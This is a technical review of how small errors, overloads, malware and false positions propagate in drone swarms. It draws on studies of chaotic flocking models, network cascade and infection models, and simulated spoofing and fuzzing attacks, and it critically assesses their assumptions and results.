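Miranda-Filho, Sobral and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov exponent in the Vicsek model*, measured the exponent for Vicsek's noisy alignment rule. They simulated a flock and calculated how a tiny change to its positions and headings would develop. They applied the same random errors to the original and the changed flock, so the exponent measures the growth of the change and not the noise. Their main runs used up to about one million points, and runs at other densities used up to two million.

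The exponent depends on the strength of the noise, η. It is zero without noise and stays close to zero while the flock is ordered, a state that Miranda-Filho and colleagues call slightly chaotic. The common direction disappears at about η = 2.25, when the random error can turn a point by up to 64° either way at each step. The exponent has a small peak there and then falls again. It rises steeply only above 3.78, or 108° either way, where the points disperse like a gas. At the maximum noise of 2π every heading is completely random, and the exponent approaches 0.5 as the number of points increases. (The two thresholds are for a density of four points per unit area and shift at other densities.)

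The crowd in the 14-step example therefore has no common direction. A swarm whose drones turned at random by up to 180° at every step would already have failed, even without a compromised drone.

Averaging headings that nearly cancel causes the chaos. If three neighbours fly at 0°, 120° and 239°, their average heading is about 150°. If the third turns by 2°, to 241°, the average swings to about −30°, almost the opposite direction. In an ordered flock with headings of 0°, 10° and 20°, the same 2° turn moves the average by about 0.7°. Miranda-Filho and colleagues point out that the exponent would be zero if the points ignored their neighbours and turned at random, because nothing would enlarge a difference in heading.

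### Assumptions that produce chaos

Other models become chaotic with little or no noise, but each has an ingredient that the basic alignment rule lacks.

In *Flocking at the edge of chaos* (Bhattacharya and Chakraborty, 2018), small disturbances grow because particles change neighbours abruptly. The model has no noise and no alignment rule. Each particle tends towards a preferred speed and is linked by spring-like forces to a fixed number of others. The space around it has an inner side, which contains the centre of the flock, and an outer side. The m nearest particles on the inner side attract it when they are too far away and repel it when they are too close, while the m nearest on the outer side can only repel it.

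Bhattacharya and Chakraborty simulated 512 particles and found positive exponents for every m they tried. The table also lists how long a difference would take to grow a thousandfold at each rate. One unit of time is how long a particle takes to cover the preferred spacing at the preferred speed.

| m | Largest exponent | Time to grow a thousandfold | Does the group travel together? |
|---|---|---|---|
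| 1 | 1.72 | 4 | No |
| 2 | 1.42 | 5 | No |
| 3 | 0.28 | 25 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.17 | 41 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.08 | 86 | Yes |

The paper explains the growth by following one particle and its three inner neighbours. If one of these neighbours moves slightly and crosses the dividing line, a more distant particle takes its place. The force on the first particle then changes suddenly in size and direction, and tends to push the lost neighbour further away. With more neighbours, each replacement has less effect on the average force.

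A flock can have a positive exponent and still stay together. With m = 3, the group travelled at about 98 per cent of the preferred speed, so the particles were flying almost in parallel, but they kept changing places and the group's path wandered. If drones behaved like this at 10 m spacing and 5 m/s, one time unit would be two seconds, and a one-centimetre difference would make their arrangement unpredictable in less than a minute. Whether that is harmful depends on whether the drones still avoid each other, which the exponent does not measure.

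*Scale free chaos in the confined Vicsek flocking model* (González-Albaladejo, Carpio and Bonilla, 2023) models midge swarms by adding a pull towards a fixed central point to the Vicsek rule. Each midge is a point moving at constant speed, so it cannot stop at the centre and has to keep turning back. In noise-free runs with a very strong pull, all 128 points reversed direction at every step. As the pull weakened, the motion became more complicated and eventually chaotic. Without the pull, the chaos disappeared.

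Disturbances grow slowly in this chaos. At the transition González-Albaladejo and colleagues examined in a swarm of 100 points, the exponent was about 0.003 per step without noise and 0.048 at a noise level of 1. A disturbance would take about 2,300 steps to grow a thousandfold in the first case and 145 in the second. In *Mean field theory of chaotic insect swarms*, González-Albaladejo and Bonilla (2023) reduced the model to the motion of the swarm's centre and found that, when the pull is weak, the exponent is proportional to the square root of the pull's strength, so a pull a quarter as strong halves the exponent. Midge swarms have almost no common direction, so the model is closer to drones circling over a fixed point than to a travelling formation.

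Chaos can also occur in systems with delays. In *Intermittent Flocking and Fractal Collective Order Induced by Time-Varying Delays* (2026), some patterns of changing delay make particles flock intermittently, and their headings stay almost constant for long periods. The heading equation is already chaotic for a particle with no neighbours, so the example does not show that late messages would make an otherwise stable swarm chaotic.

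*Numerical Modeling of Flocking Dynamics with Topological Interactions* (Menci, Paul and colleagues, 2025) shows another way the number of neighbours matters. Its agents rank one another by nearness and match velocities with those that rank high enough. In the smallest example, three agents on a line each follow only their nearest neighbour. The outer two start at −1 and 1, each moving outward at speed 1, and the middle one starts at rest near 0. If it starts slightly to the right of 0, it and the right-hand agent are each other's nearest neighbour and settle on a velocity of 0.5. The left-hand agent follows the middle one, so all three end up moving right. If the middle agent starts slightly to the left of 0, all three end up moving left at the same speed. At exactly 0, the equations have both solutions.

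This is closer to a threshold effect, although Menci and colleagues describe it as sensitive dependence on initial conditions. The outcome is sensitive to the middle agent's starting value only at 0. An agent that starts at 0.2 instead of 0.1 still goes right, whereas chaos would magnify a small difference almost anywhere. Menci and colleagues do not compute a Lyapunov exponent.

The researchers also tested a larger case, with two groups of 45 agents and a small group of ten between them. The small group joined whichever large group was closer. The researchers call the change in the small group's starting position small, but it was more than a quarter of the distance between the large groups. For a swarm, the threshold is the more important finding. Even without chaos, an attacker could send a healthy drone off with the wrong group by causing a position error that changes which drones count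 as nearest.

### Errors that grow along a line

Errors can also grow from one drone to the next without any chaos. In a line with string instability, each follower responds to the drone ahead with a slightly larger movement. If each follower multiplies the error by 1.1, a one-metre sway at the front grows to about 6.7 metres (1.1²⁰) after 20 followers. If the factor is 0.9, the sway shrinks to about 12 cm.

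Control theory has a well-known result for formations in which each drone follows only its predecessor. If every drone tries to keep a fixed distance and uses only its position and speed relative to the drone ahead, no tuning can prevent slow oscillations from growing. The simplest rule of this type sets the follower's acceleration to

k × (error in the gap) + c × (difference in speed)

where k and c are positive constants. When the drone ahead sways with angular frequency ω, the follower's sway is G times as large, with

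G² = (k² + c²ω²) / ((k − ω²)² + c²ω²)

The numerator and denominator differ only in their first terms, so G is greater than 1 whenever ω² is less than 2k. Some slow oscillations therefore grow whatever the value of k. A larger c reduces this growth but never eliminates it. With k = 1 and c = 3, in units of seconds, the sway that grows most has a period of about 10 seconds. It grows by about 8 per cent at each drone, reaching 4.5 times its original size after 20 followers. Some slow oscillations also grow under more complicated linear rules, as long as the rules use only the gap to the drone ahead.

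Designers can avoid the problem by letting the gap increase with speed. If each drone adds the distance it flies in h seconds to its gap, the growth stops once 2ch + kh² is at least 2. In the example, h has to be about 0.32 seconds, which adds 3.2 m to the gap at 10 m/s. Designers can also give each drone a reference that does not pass along the line, such as the leader's broadcast position, but a compromised leader would then mislead every follower directly.

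This kind of growth is proportional to the original disturbance and keeps its form. If each follower amplifies the sway by a factor of 1.1, a 1 cm sway reaches only 6.7 cm after 20 followers, and it stops growing at the last drone. When the first drone stops swaying, the line settles down. A constant position error does not grow, because G is exactly 1 at zero frequency. If the front drone is 8 m off course, each drone behind it ends up 8 m off course.

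The result does not apply directly to swarms in which drones respond to several neighbours at once. Compact swarms also have shorter chains. Even if the factor of 1.1 applied, an error would grow to only 1.5 times its original size across four drones. The risk is greatest in long columns and in leader-follower formations where each drone steers by the one in front, like the five-drone line in the first section.

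### Starlings and false alarms

Starling flocks suggest that an orderly group may also be vulnerable because influence travels far within it. Each bird interacts with a roughly fixed number of nearest neighbours, yet the whole flock turns together. In 2010, Cavagna and colleagues published measurements of how far apart birds can be while their movements remain related. They subtracted the flock's average velocity from each bird's and compared the remaining deviations at different distances between birds. The correlation length is the distance at which the average similarity of these deviations falls to zero.

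According to Bhattacharya and Chakraborty, the correlation between birds' deviations from the flock's average fell to zero at a distance of about 0.35 times the length of the flock, whatever its size. In a flock 100 m long, birds 30 m apart would still tend to deviate in the same direction, as would birds 60 m apart in a flock 200 m long. The scaling with flock size is striking, whereas a zero point is expected because deviations from an average add up to zero, so negative correlations must balance the positive ones. Bhattacharya and Chakraborty cite a similar ratio of 0.3 for clusters of bacteria and obtained 0.29 in their own model.

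People often infer that a group that passes on true alarms quickly must also pass on false ones quickly. This follows if each drone responds only to its neighbours' movements, because a neighbour's turn provides the same input whether a real obstacle or a false position caused it. The starling data are consistent with the inference but do not test it, since they measure ordinary fluctuations and contain no false alarms. A correlation between two birds also does not show which influenced the other, or whether both responded to something else.

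The filter from the previous section protects the swarm from a single false warning, but it can also delay the response to a real one. For example, three drones fly on headings of 0°, 2° and 4°, and a fourth turns to 90° because it has detected a mast. With f = 1, each of the other three discards the 90° heading as extreme, just as it would if the fourth drone were compromised. If a second drone then detects the mast and turns, the filter lets at least one of the two warnings through to the remaining drones.

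*Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments on the responsiveness of a swarm of ten real drones. Each drone adjusted its course to two influential neighbours, and the researchers varied how strongly it aligned with them. With weak alignment the drones stayed together but pointed in different directions, and with strong alignment they flew in parallel. The degree of alignment fluctuated most between these two states. In theory, a group's response to a disturbance is proportional to such fluctuations, so the swarm should be most sensitive in this intermediate range. In simulations, the fluctuations in this range were larger with 20 drones than with ten.

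When an intruder drone approached, the swarm turned quickly, spread out and returned to high alignment within seconds. This suggests that a swarm can respond strongly to a disturbance and still recover. However, the intruder was a real external threat, and the control law made the drones react directly to it as well as to their neighbours. The experiment therefore cannot separate the response that spread between drones from their direct reactions to the intruder. It also did not test a swarm member raising a false alarm.

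Chaos would limit how far an alarm could travel in a recognisable form. González-Albaladejo, Carpio and Bonilla give an upper bound on the correlation length, equal to the speed at which influence spreads divided by the Lyapunov exponent. If influence travels at 10 m/s and the exponent is 0.5 per second, deviations can remain correlated over at most about 20 m. At the same speed, a swarm in which one drone's turn reliably affects drones 100 m away would need an exponent of 0.1 per second or less. A false turn can therefore spread furthest in an orderly swarm.

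### How well the comparison fits

In writing about drones, "chaos" often just means disorder. For example, *Chaos Detection and Mitigation in Swarm of Drones using Machine Learning Techniques* (Nebe, Sanni and colleagues, 2022) classifies a flight as chaotic if software trained on normal flight data reconstructs its data poorly. This method may detect faults, but unusual data do not show that nearby starting states move apart exponentially.

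As in the butterfly effect, interactions between drones can turn a local error into a much larger effect, and the size of the error alone does not determine the damage. Some models of well-ordered flocks are also chaotic in the strict sense. In such a swarm, nobody could predict the drones' exact arrangement far in advance, and a slight change at the start could alter which drones later passed close to an obstacle.

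Lorenz's own propositions count against taking the butterfly comparison further. If a one-centimetre error in one compromised drone could wreck a swarm, so could a gust of wind or the normal GPS error of any healthy member. Yet the 30 quadcopters that Vásárhelyi and colleagues flew outdoors flew together successfully despite noisy positions and delayed messages. Those flights make it unlikely that the swarm amplified every small error into a failure, though they don't rule out rare moments when a small error matters.

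The second proposition, that a flap can prevent a tornado as easily as cause one, fits an attack even less well. A chaotic swarm would amplify all disturbances, including the attacker's, and an attacker who did not know the exact state of every drone could not predict the result. That might be enough for an attacker who only wanted disorder, but one who wants to move a particular drone into an obstacle benefits from a swarm that responds predictably, as an averaging group does to a stubborn drone.

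In a simulation, researchers could distinguish these mechanisms by repeating a run with half the disturbance:

| Mechanism | Effect of halving the disturbance |
|---|---|
| Chaos | The difference becomes just as large, but slightly later: 1.4 steps later at an exponent of 0.5 |
| Steady influence under averaging | The group moves half as far |
| Growth along a line | The last drone sways half as far |
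| Threshold | The outcome is the same, or the effect disappears altogether |

The crash that Yao and colleagues simulated looks most like a threshold case. If the error in drone 4's position had been slightly smaller, drone 5 might have passed the obstacle safely. Timing also mattered, since the same error in open air would have been harmless. The collisions that attack-search software finds also depend on crossing a limit, as do the tipping points in network models where one more loss disconnects a group. Someone assessing a swarm would learn more from its smallest safety margins, such as the distance by which each drone clears an obstacle, than from its Lyapunov exponent.

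## Network models of overload, lost links and spreading malware

Drones in a swarm may relay each other's data and run the same software. A failure can spread through the relay links or the shared software even if no drone reports a false position. Researchers study this with network models, in which each drone is a node and each radio link connects two nodes. Most of these models leave out the details of flight, so a drone that "fails" in them has stopped working or lost contact but has not necessarily crashed.

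### Overload

Motter and Lai, in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (2002), modelled how overload spreads. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic per time step along the shortest path, and a node's load L is the number of shortest paths that run through it. Its capacity is

C = (1 + α)L

where L is the load before anything fails and α is the spare capacity, so α = 0.2 means 20 per cent. When a node fails, traffic moves to new shortest paths. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails permanently, the traffic moves again, and this continues until no node is overloaded.

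For example, five drones, A to E, relay 100 units of video from other drones to a ground station. Each has 50 per cent spare capacity. For simplicity, the surviving relays share a failed relay's traffic equally.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Capacity | 60 | 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Load after A fails | – | 30 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Load after D and E fail | – | 50 | 50 | – | – |

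When A crashes, each of the others takes on 10 more units. D and E exceed their capacity and fail, while B and C reach their limit exactly but keep working. The traffic from D and E then overloads B and C, and the group carries nothing. This is a cascade in the strict sense, because B and C survived the loss of A and failed only because D and E did.

If D had crashed instead, the others would have gained 2.5 units each and kept working. The group would also have survived the loss of any one relay if all five had carried 20 units, because each survivor would then have carried 25 units, below its capacity of 30.

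Motter and Lai found the same pattern in large networks, where big cascades occurred only when loads were uneven and a heavily loaded node failed first. In simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes with a few highly connected hubs and α = 0.2, removing one hub shut down or disconnected more than 3,000 other nodes. Removing a random node usually did little. When every node had three links, 5 per cent spare capacity was enough to prevent cascades. With the same spare capacity, a network with hubs and about as many links could shrink to less than a tenth of its size.

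The most dangerous node may not be the one with the most links. Motter and Lai also ran the model on a map of the western US power grid. Removing a node with a very high load left less than half of the grid connected, even when every node could carry twice its normal load, but removing the nodes with the most links caused no large cascade. In a swarm, a drone with only two links could be critical if it joins two halves of the group. *Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applies the model to links instead of nodes and finds that the overloaded links can be far from the one that failed first.

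Assuming that an overloaded node fails completely is harsh for radios, since a congested radio may only delay or lose some messages. *UAV Swarm Resilience Assessment Considering Load Balancing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) keeps the capacity rule but lets an overloaded drone continue at a reduced rate, equal to its capacity divided by its load. A failed drone's neighbours take over its traffic in proportion to what they already carry. Under these rules, losing A in the relay example would leave B with 33.3 units and a capacity of 30, so B would work at 90 per cent, as would C, D and E. The group would deliver 90 of the 100 units, compared with none if overloaded drones failed completely.

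Zhang and colleagues simulated networks of 100 drones and 200 links and removed the best-connected drones first. Performance fell fastest in networks with hubs and slowest in those where every drone had the same number of links. Performance did not return to its original level even after all the drones were repaired. The researchers attribute this to uneven loads, because the simulation removed drones by number of links but repaired them in random order.

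### Traffic in a real swarm

Relay cascades cannot occur if every drone can reach every other directly, because no drone relays another's traffic. Losing a drone then only reduces radio traffic.

Radio range also limits how uneven a swarm's network can be. In the hub networks of these simulations, one drone may link to many others that have no links among themselves. If all drones fly at the same height and have the same radio range, at most five can be within range of a hub and out of range of one another. Any further neighbours can bypass the hub through a nearby drone. Models with large hubs therefore fit a swarm with an assigned gateway better than one in which every drone links to those nearby.

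Steering data take up little network capacity. If each of 30 drones sends a 50-byte position message ten times a second, the total is 120 kilobits per second, less than a thirtieth of a single 4-megabit-per-second video stream. Overload is therefore most plausible where a few relays carry video or other sensor data to the ground. Such overload threatens the mission more than the flight, but it could endanger the flight if position messages had to queue behind video on the same channel. In the flocking simulations described earlier, drones collided when data arrived a second late.

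A compromised relay that keeps accepting traffic and discards it would not trigger a cascade, because no other drone's load rises.

### Crashed members and failed relays

In *Failure analysis of unmanned autonomous swarm considering cascading effects*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2022) simulated swarms of 10 to 500 members in which some members crashed and the rest tried to repair the group. They measured resilience, which covers both how far the swarm degraded and how well it recovered.

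*Research on resilience model of UAV swarm based on complex network dynamics* (Wei, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) describes a tipping point that Xu and colleagues found in swarm recovery. Recovery took longer as the share of crashed members rose, and near 50 per cent the swarm could no longer recover, whatever its size. Because the tipping point involves such heavy losses, it gives no reason to think that one crashed drone could make a swarm collapse.

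Xu and colleagues also found that larger swarms lost more resilience than smaller ones when a small share of members failed. Swarm size did not affect the cascade itself but strongly affected the repair and the final performance. The study compared equal shares, and ten per cent is one drone in a swarm of 10 but 50 drones in a swarm of 500, so the finding does not mean that losing one drone harms a large swarm more than a small one.

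Losing the members with the most neighbours did much more harm than losing random ones. The overload models gave a similar result for networks with hubs. In both cases the failed members stop working and send no false data, so the results apply to a compromised drone only if an attacker disables it or the others exclude it.

*Phased UAV Swarm Mission Reliability Assessment Considering Cascading Failures* (Ren and Xing, 2026) starts from the failure of a relay and calculates how likely a swarm's mission is to succeed. The swarm contains different types of drone, and the mission has several phases. The method splits the swarm's reliability problem into smaller, independent problems.

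A simpler case with one phase shows why splitting the problem helps. Suppose a relay has a 0.95 probability of working throughout a mission, each of four camera drones has a 0.9 probability, and the mission needs at least three cameras. The probability that at least three cameras work is 0.948. The ground receives no pictures if the relay fails, so the mission succeeds with a probability of 0.95 × 0.948, or 0.90. A backup relay would raise this to 0.945 and a fifth camera drone to 0.942, so a planner could choose whichever was cheaper. This calculation assumes that drones fail independently, but jamming could disable both relays and make the backup useless.

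Ren and Xing applied their method to a two-phase rescue mission to trace how the failure spreads and affects the mission's reliability, and then to balance reliability against cost. The method is mainly useful for comparing designs, because its results depend on the failure probabilities that the planner enters. If a relay's failure only cuts off the drones that depend on it, this is one-step propagation rather than a cascade, however many drones lose contact.

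### Infection models and the threshold for spread

Malicious code can copy itself, so researchers often describe its spread with models from epidemiology. The SIR model puts every drone in one of three states. A susceptible drone is uninfected but has the weakness that the code exploits. An infected drone runs the code and can pass it on. A recovered drone no longer runs the code and cannot catch it again.

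In the simplest version, each infected drone is in contact with k others, passes the code to each susceptible one at a rate β, and recovers at a rate σ. In a swarm of N drones, of which S are susceptible and I infected, the number infected changes at the rate

dI/dt = (βkS/N − σ)I

At the start, almost every drone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the infection grows only if βk/σ is greater than 1. This ratio, R₀, is the average number of drones that the first infected drone infects before it recovers.

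Suppose an infected drone has four contacts, infects each at a rate of 2 per cent per minute and recovers after ten minutes on average. R₀ is then 0.8, and the infection soon dies out. At 3 per cent per minute R₀ is 1.2, and an outbreak that takes hold eventually reaches about 31 per cent of a large swarm. At an R₀ of 2 it reaches about 80 per cent. Even when R₀ is above 1, an infection that starts in one drone may die out by chance. The probability of this in the model is about 1/R₀, which is 83 per cent for an R₀ of 1.2 and 50 per cent for an R₀ of 2.

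Cleaning a drone without fixing its vulnerability leaves it open to reinfection. The SIS (susceptible–infected–susceptible) model describes this case. The threshold is the same, but above it the infection can persist, with about 1 − 1/R₀ of the drones infected at any time.

Wei and colleagues used an SIS model (β = 0.15, σ = 0.1) for 100 simulated drones on a surveillance mission. The number of healthy drones fell faster when the attack began at one of the five best-connected drones than when it began at one of the five least connected. This is plausible because a well-connected drone can infect more neighbours early on.

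Wei and colleagues' equations are harder to trust. The recovery term grows until a drone's probability of infection reaches one third, then falls to zero at 100 per cent, so a fully infected swarm would never recover. For a drone with all its neighbours in range, their formula for the final state reduces to 1 − β/σ. With the values they chose, this is −0.5, which cannot be a probability, whereas the standard SIS model would settle with about a third of the drones infected. They also conclude that network structure does not affect performance, but they compared four networks built by the same rule, so they could not have detected the effect of a different structure.

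*Tipping Dynamics and Critical Recovery in Interdependent UAV Swarm Networks* (Wang and Lu, 2025) adds a fourth state for permanently lost drones and a second network representing how the drones' tasks depend on each other. In its simulations, whether the swarm recovered depended on the recovery rate, the size of the network and the chance of restoring high-priority drones. The paper applies the model to faults in general, which requires a stronger assumption than applying it to malware, because a fault such as a worn motor does not copy itself. A model of this kind therefore needs a separate reason why one drone's fault would produce the same fault in another.

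### Speed, spare drones and cut links

The threshold matters less if nobody can clean a drone during the flight, because the recovery rate is then zero and code that can pass between drones will eventually reach every connected drone with the weakness. Whether it does so before the mission ends matters more.

*Analyzing the viability of UAV missions facing cyber attacks* (Soikkeli, Perner and Lupu, 2021) models this race for a group of drones surveying a wildfire. It uses Petri nets, which represent a process as tokens that move between states when particular events occur. The model tracks an attack as it spreads from drone to drone along the communication links and estimates how much of the survey the group can still complete.

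*Cyber-attack impacts on multi-UAV missions*, a summary of work from the European cybersecurity project CONCORDIA, describes repair as generally unsuitable because batteries keep missions short. Spare drones can restore some of the lost capacity, but whether that is enough depends on how fast the attack spreads. Cutting communication links or removing compromised drones can greatly reduce both the damage and the number of spares needed, provided this happens early and quickly enough. When the attack was spreading at the same time as it was being contained, the outcome was hard to predict by intuition.

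A short delay in isolating infected drones can leave a swarm with too few to cover its area. Suppose a swarm of 40 drones needs 30 for coverage, and the number infected starts at one and doubles every minute. If the operator isolates the infected drones after two minutes, the swarm loses four and needs no spares. After four minutes, it loses 16 and needs six spares.

This example assumes that the operator knows which drones are infected. An operator who doesn't know could still stop the spread by cutting every link, but the drones could then no longer coordinate. Spare drones that run the same software can also become infected if they join while the malware is still spreading.

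### Shared software and trust

Malware can spread between drones in flight only if they share a weakness and one drone has a route to exploit it in another. Identical drones running the same software are likely to share a weakness. Different models may also share components. For example, the autopilot programs PX4 and ArduPilot both use the MAVLink communication protocol.

The route by which malware would spread is less certain. *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a talk in which the security researcher Nick Aleks discussed using one infected drone to compromise others or the ground station. The approach relies on existing trust between members of the group. This second-hand account is very brief and doesn't give a rate of spread or the number of drones reached in succession. It supports the idea that a compromise could pass between drones, but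 it isn't evidence of an outbreak in a flying swarm.

A healthy drone that trusts its neighbours' messages becomes infected only if a message exploits a further flaw in its software, or if the drone accepts commands or updates from its neighbours.

Wang and colleagues write that attacks spreading from drone to drone typically involve several vulnerabilities, and that changing links make the attacker's path hard to trace. If each step needs a different vulnerability, a model with one constant infection rate may overestimate the spread.

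Varying the software across drones can slow an infection. In *Improving resilience to cyber-attacks by analysing system output impacts and costs* (2022), Soikkeli studied backup systems and found that combining redundancy with diversity can be effective, though the benefit has to outweigh the added maintenance cost. In the simple infection model, if half of each drone's contacts run software without the weakness, R₀ halves. An R₀ of 1.5 would fall to 0.75, and the infection would die out.

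### Measured and chosen inputs

Many of the models come from other fields. Yuan, Shen and colleagues note in *Cascading failure modeling and survivability analysis of weak-communication underwater unmanned swarm networks* that existing cascade models mainly concern power grids and traffic. Their paper is about underwater swarms, whose acoustic links are unstable, but drones also lose radio contact in ways that a fixed network does not represent.

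The models with published settings rely mostly on values that the researchers chose:

| Model | Measured inputs | Chosen inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Motter and Lai | Maps of the Internet and the western US power grid | Equal traffic between all pairs of nodes; spare capacity |
| Zhang and colleagues | None listed | 100 drones and 200 links; loads calculated from the number of links; 10 per cent chance of repair per time step |
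| Xu and colleagues | None listed | Speed of 1 m/s; interaction range of 6 m; 10 to 500 members |
| Wei and colleagues | None listed | Infection and recovery rates; network with hubs |

Such values are reasonable for comparing designs, since every design is tested under the same assumptions. They are a poor basis for predicting how many drones a real swarm would lose, especially near a threshold. With the recovery rate that Wei and colleagues chose, lowering the infection rate from 0.15 to 0.09 would change the outcome of the standard SIS model from a third of the drones infected to none. To predict the outcome for a particular swarm, its operators would have to measure each relay's traffic and capacity, and how quickly a compromise spreads between drones running that swarm's software.

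## Simulated attacks on one drone

In a simulator, researchers can fly the same mission twice, once normally and once with a fault in one drone, and see what the fault changed. They often find damaging faults by fuzzing, which is automated testing that tries many inputs to find one that makes a system fail. These tests provide direct evidence that a false position in one drone can make another crash. They also produce failure rates close to 100 per cent, but these rates do not mean that such crashes are likely in ordinary flight.

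### How a false position crashes a healthy drone

Yao and colleagues tested two control programs in SwarmLab, a swarm simulator. The Vicsek algorithm is based on the 2018 drone model. The Olfati-Saber algorithm dates from 2002 and treats neighbours and obstacles as sources of attraction and repulsion. Both avoid collisions using GPS positions alone, with no camera or range sensor to detect when a neighbour is not at its reported position.

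With the Vicsek algorithm, the healthy drone always crashed into an obstacle, as drone 5 did in the five-drone example from the first section. An example with invented numbers illustrates how a small GPS error could cause this. Suppose the software pushes drone 5 sideways, away from the obstacle, at 1.5 metres per second, while its attraction to drone 4 pulls it back at 1 metre per second. Drone 5 then moves clear at 0.5 metres per second. Suppose the attraction also grows by 0.1 metres per second for every metre between the two drones. If a false GPS position makes drone 4 appear 10 metres further away, the pull rises to 2 metres per second, and drone 5 moves towards the obstacle at 0.5 metres per second. With a 5-metre error, the push and pull would cancel out, and drone 5 would fly straight on into the obstacle.

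Drone 5 has the correct positions for itself and the obstacle throughout, and its avoidance rule works as designed. Yao and colleagues conclude that the Vicsek algorithm prioritizes formation over avoiding collisions.

The Olfati-Saber algorithm has the opposite priority, and a drone may stop rather than hit an obstacle. In the crashes that Yao and colleagues describe for this algorithm, healthy drones hit each other. In one scenario, a healthy drone follows the false position towards an obstacle and stops because the drones around it block every way out, and a second healthy drone flies into it. In another, a healthy drone following the false position swerves around an obstacle and crosses the path of a drone exploring the area.

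### The search and its results

The Vicsek swarm had to reach a destination about 230 metres away, with one obstacle roughly halfway. The Olfati-Saber swarm explored a square 300 metres on each side that contained 14 obstacles. Yao and colleagues used swarms of 5, 10 and 15 drones and gave one drone a constant sideways position error of 5 or 10 metres. They ran 100 missions for each combination of swarm type, size and error, or 1,200 in all. Without the error, none of the missions had a collision. With it, the search succeeded on a mission if a healthy drone crashed or stopped making progress, not counting crashes that involved the drone with the error.

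The search has to find a pair of drones in which an error in one endangers the other, and then how long the error must last to cause a collision. If the error is too brief, the healthy drone still passes the obstacle on its usual side, and if it lasts too long, the healthy drone may pass safely on the other side. For example, a drone might pass 3 metres to the left of the obstacle in a normal flight and 4 metres to the right when the error lasts for the whole mission. If its path shifts smoothly as the error gets longer, some duration in between must make it hit the obstacle. SwarmFuzzBinary, a tool that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2026, looks for pairs that show this change of side and then narrows down the duration by repeatedly halving the range.

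The table gives the percentage of missions in which it succeeded:

| Algorithm | Position error | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek | 5 m | 28 | 42 | 83 |
| Vicsek | 10 m | 49 | 65 | 94 |
| Olfati-Saber | 5 m | 61 | 87 | 97 |
| Olfati-Saber | 10 m | 75 | 99 | 100 |

With only 100 missions per setting, a rate near 50 per cent is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, but the increase with swarm size is much larger.

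Their earlier tool, SwarmFuzz (2023), estimated from a single normal flight how strongly the drones influenced each other and tried the most influential ones first. It succeeded in 21 to 74 per cent of missions with the Vicsek algorithm. For five drones and a 10-metre error, it succeeded in 49 per cent, the same as the newer tool. When Yao and colleagues replaced SwarmFuzz's guidance with random choices, the rate for that setting fell to 8 per cent.

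The equivalent comparison for the newer tool is hard to use because the paper states both that a search with well-chosen pairs but random timing found nothing in the Vicsek algorithm and that this search did almost as well there as the full tool.

### What a success rate means

The rates count missions in which a search found at least one damaging error. They do not give the chance that an ordinary error would cause a crash. If a mission allowed 1,000 possible errors and only one led to a collision, a perfect search would find it, and the mission would count as a success, even though an error picked at random would cause a crash on average only once in 1,000 flights.

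The search also has advantages over a fault or a real attacker. It can repeat exactly the same flight until something goes wrong, and the simulation has no wind or other environmental noise to change the outcome between attempts.

The 8 per cent success rate from random search is closer to the effect of an unplanned error, but it too comes from repeated attempts. Yao and colleagues allowed up to 20 attempts for each pair of drones. If the random search made 20 attempts in every mission and each was equally likely to succeed, the chance of success per attempt would be about 0.4 per cent. Even that chance applies only when one drone already has a 10-metre position error and all the others have none. Simulations of this kind cannot show how often that happens in real flights.

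A success rate is best read as a minimum for the share of missions that contain a damaging error, so a low rate does not show that a swarm is safe. The 2023 tool found no damaging errors in the Olfati-Saber algorithm, whereas the newer tool found them in 61 to 100 per cent of missions with the same algorithm, mission type and position errors. The tests differed only in how the tools searched.

Larger swarms had higher success rates partly because the search had more pairs of drones to try, each made up of one drone with a false position and one healthy drone that might crash. There are 20 such pairs in a swarm of five and 210 in a swarm of 15. If every pair had the same independent chance of producing a crash, a chance of about 1.6 per cent would give the 28 per cent success rate for five drones with a 5-metre error. The same chance would give 97 per cent for 15 drones, compared with the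 actual rate of 83 per cent. Real pairs are not independent, but the calculation shows that the success rate can rise steeply even if no individual drone becomes easier to crash.

The larger swarms were also denser, because the drones always started within the same 50-metre range, whether there were five or 15 of them. Yao and colleagues give density as the reason for the higher rates. To find out whether size alone matters, they would have had to enlarge the starting area along with the swarm.

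The two algorithms are also difficult to compare because the Olfati-Saber swarm had 14 obstacles to avoid and the Vicsek swarm had one. The Olfati-Saber swarm's higher rates may reflect a harder mission.

The success rates show one-step propagation, since an attack counts as a success if one healthy drone fails. In the scenario where a drone stops and another hits it, the first drone's failure causes the second's, which adds a second step. Yao and colleagues do not report how often this happened or how many drones crashed in each mission, so the study does not show a failure spreading through a swarm.

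### Disturbing a swarm from outside

A drone can also disrupt a swarm without sending any data, because the members move to avoid it. In *SWARMFLAWFINDER* (2022), Jung, Ahad and colleagues used a hostile outside drone that flies close to the members without ramming them. No member is compromised in these tests, but a compromised member could make the same movements. The tests also show whether a disturbance to one drone passes to the next.

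The tool measures each object's influence by removing it from the simulation. If a drone's next position changes by 60 cm without the hostile drone, by 20 cm without an obstacle and by 20 cm without a neighbour, the hostile drone accounts for 60 per cent of the total. The tool uses these percentages to recognise new behaviour, then runs small variations of the test that produced it. Removing objects in this way is similar to the test for coordination in the first section, which checks whether a drone would have survived without its neighbours' data. It can also detect indirect influence, as in the paper's illustration, where removing the hostile drone changes the course of a swarm member that was only steering around its leader.

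Jung and colleagues found 46 swarm algorithms with published source code, but only 26 ran. They excluded 22 of those, mainly because the drones did not cooperate or the software could not accept an outside drone. Of the remaining four, Adaptive Swarm flies a group of drones to a destination, SocraticSwarm and Sciadro search an area, and a program by Pietro Carnelli performs search and rescue. The swarms had 4 to 15 drones, and the tool tested each program for 24 hours.

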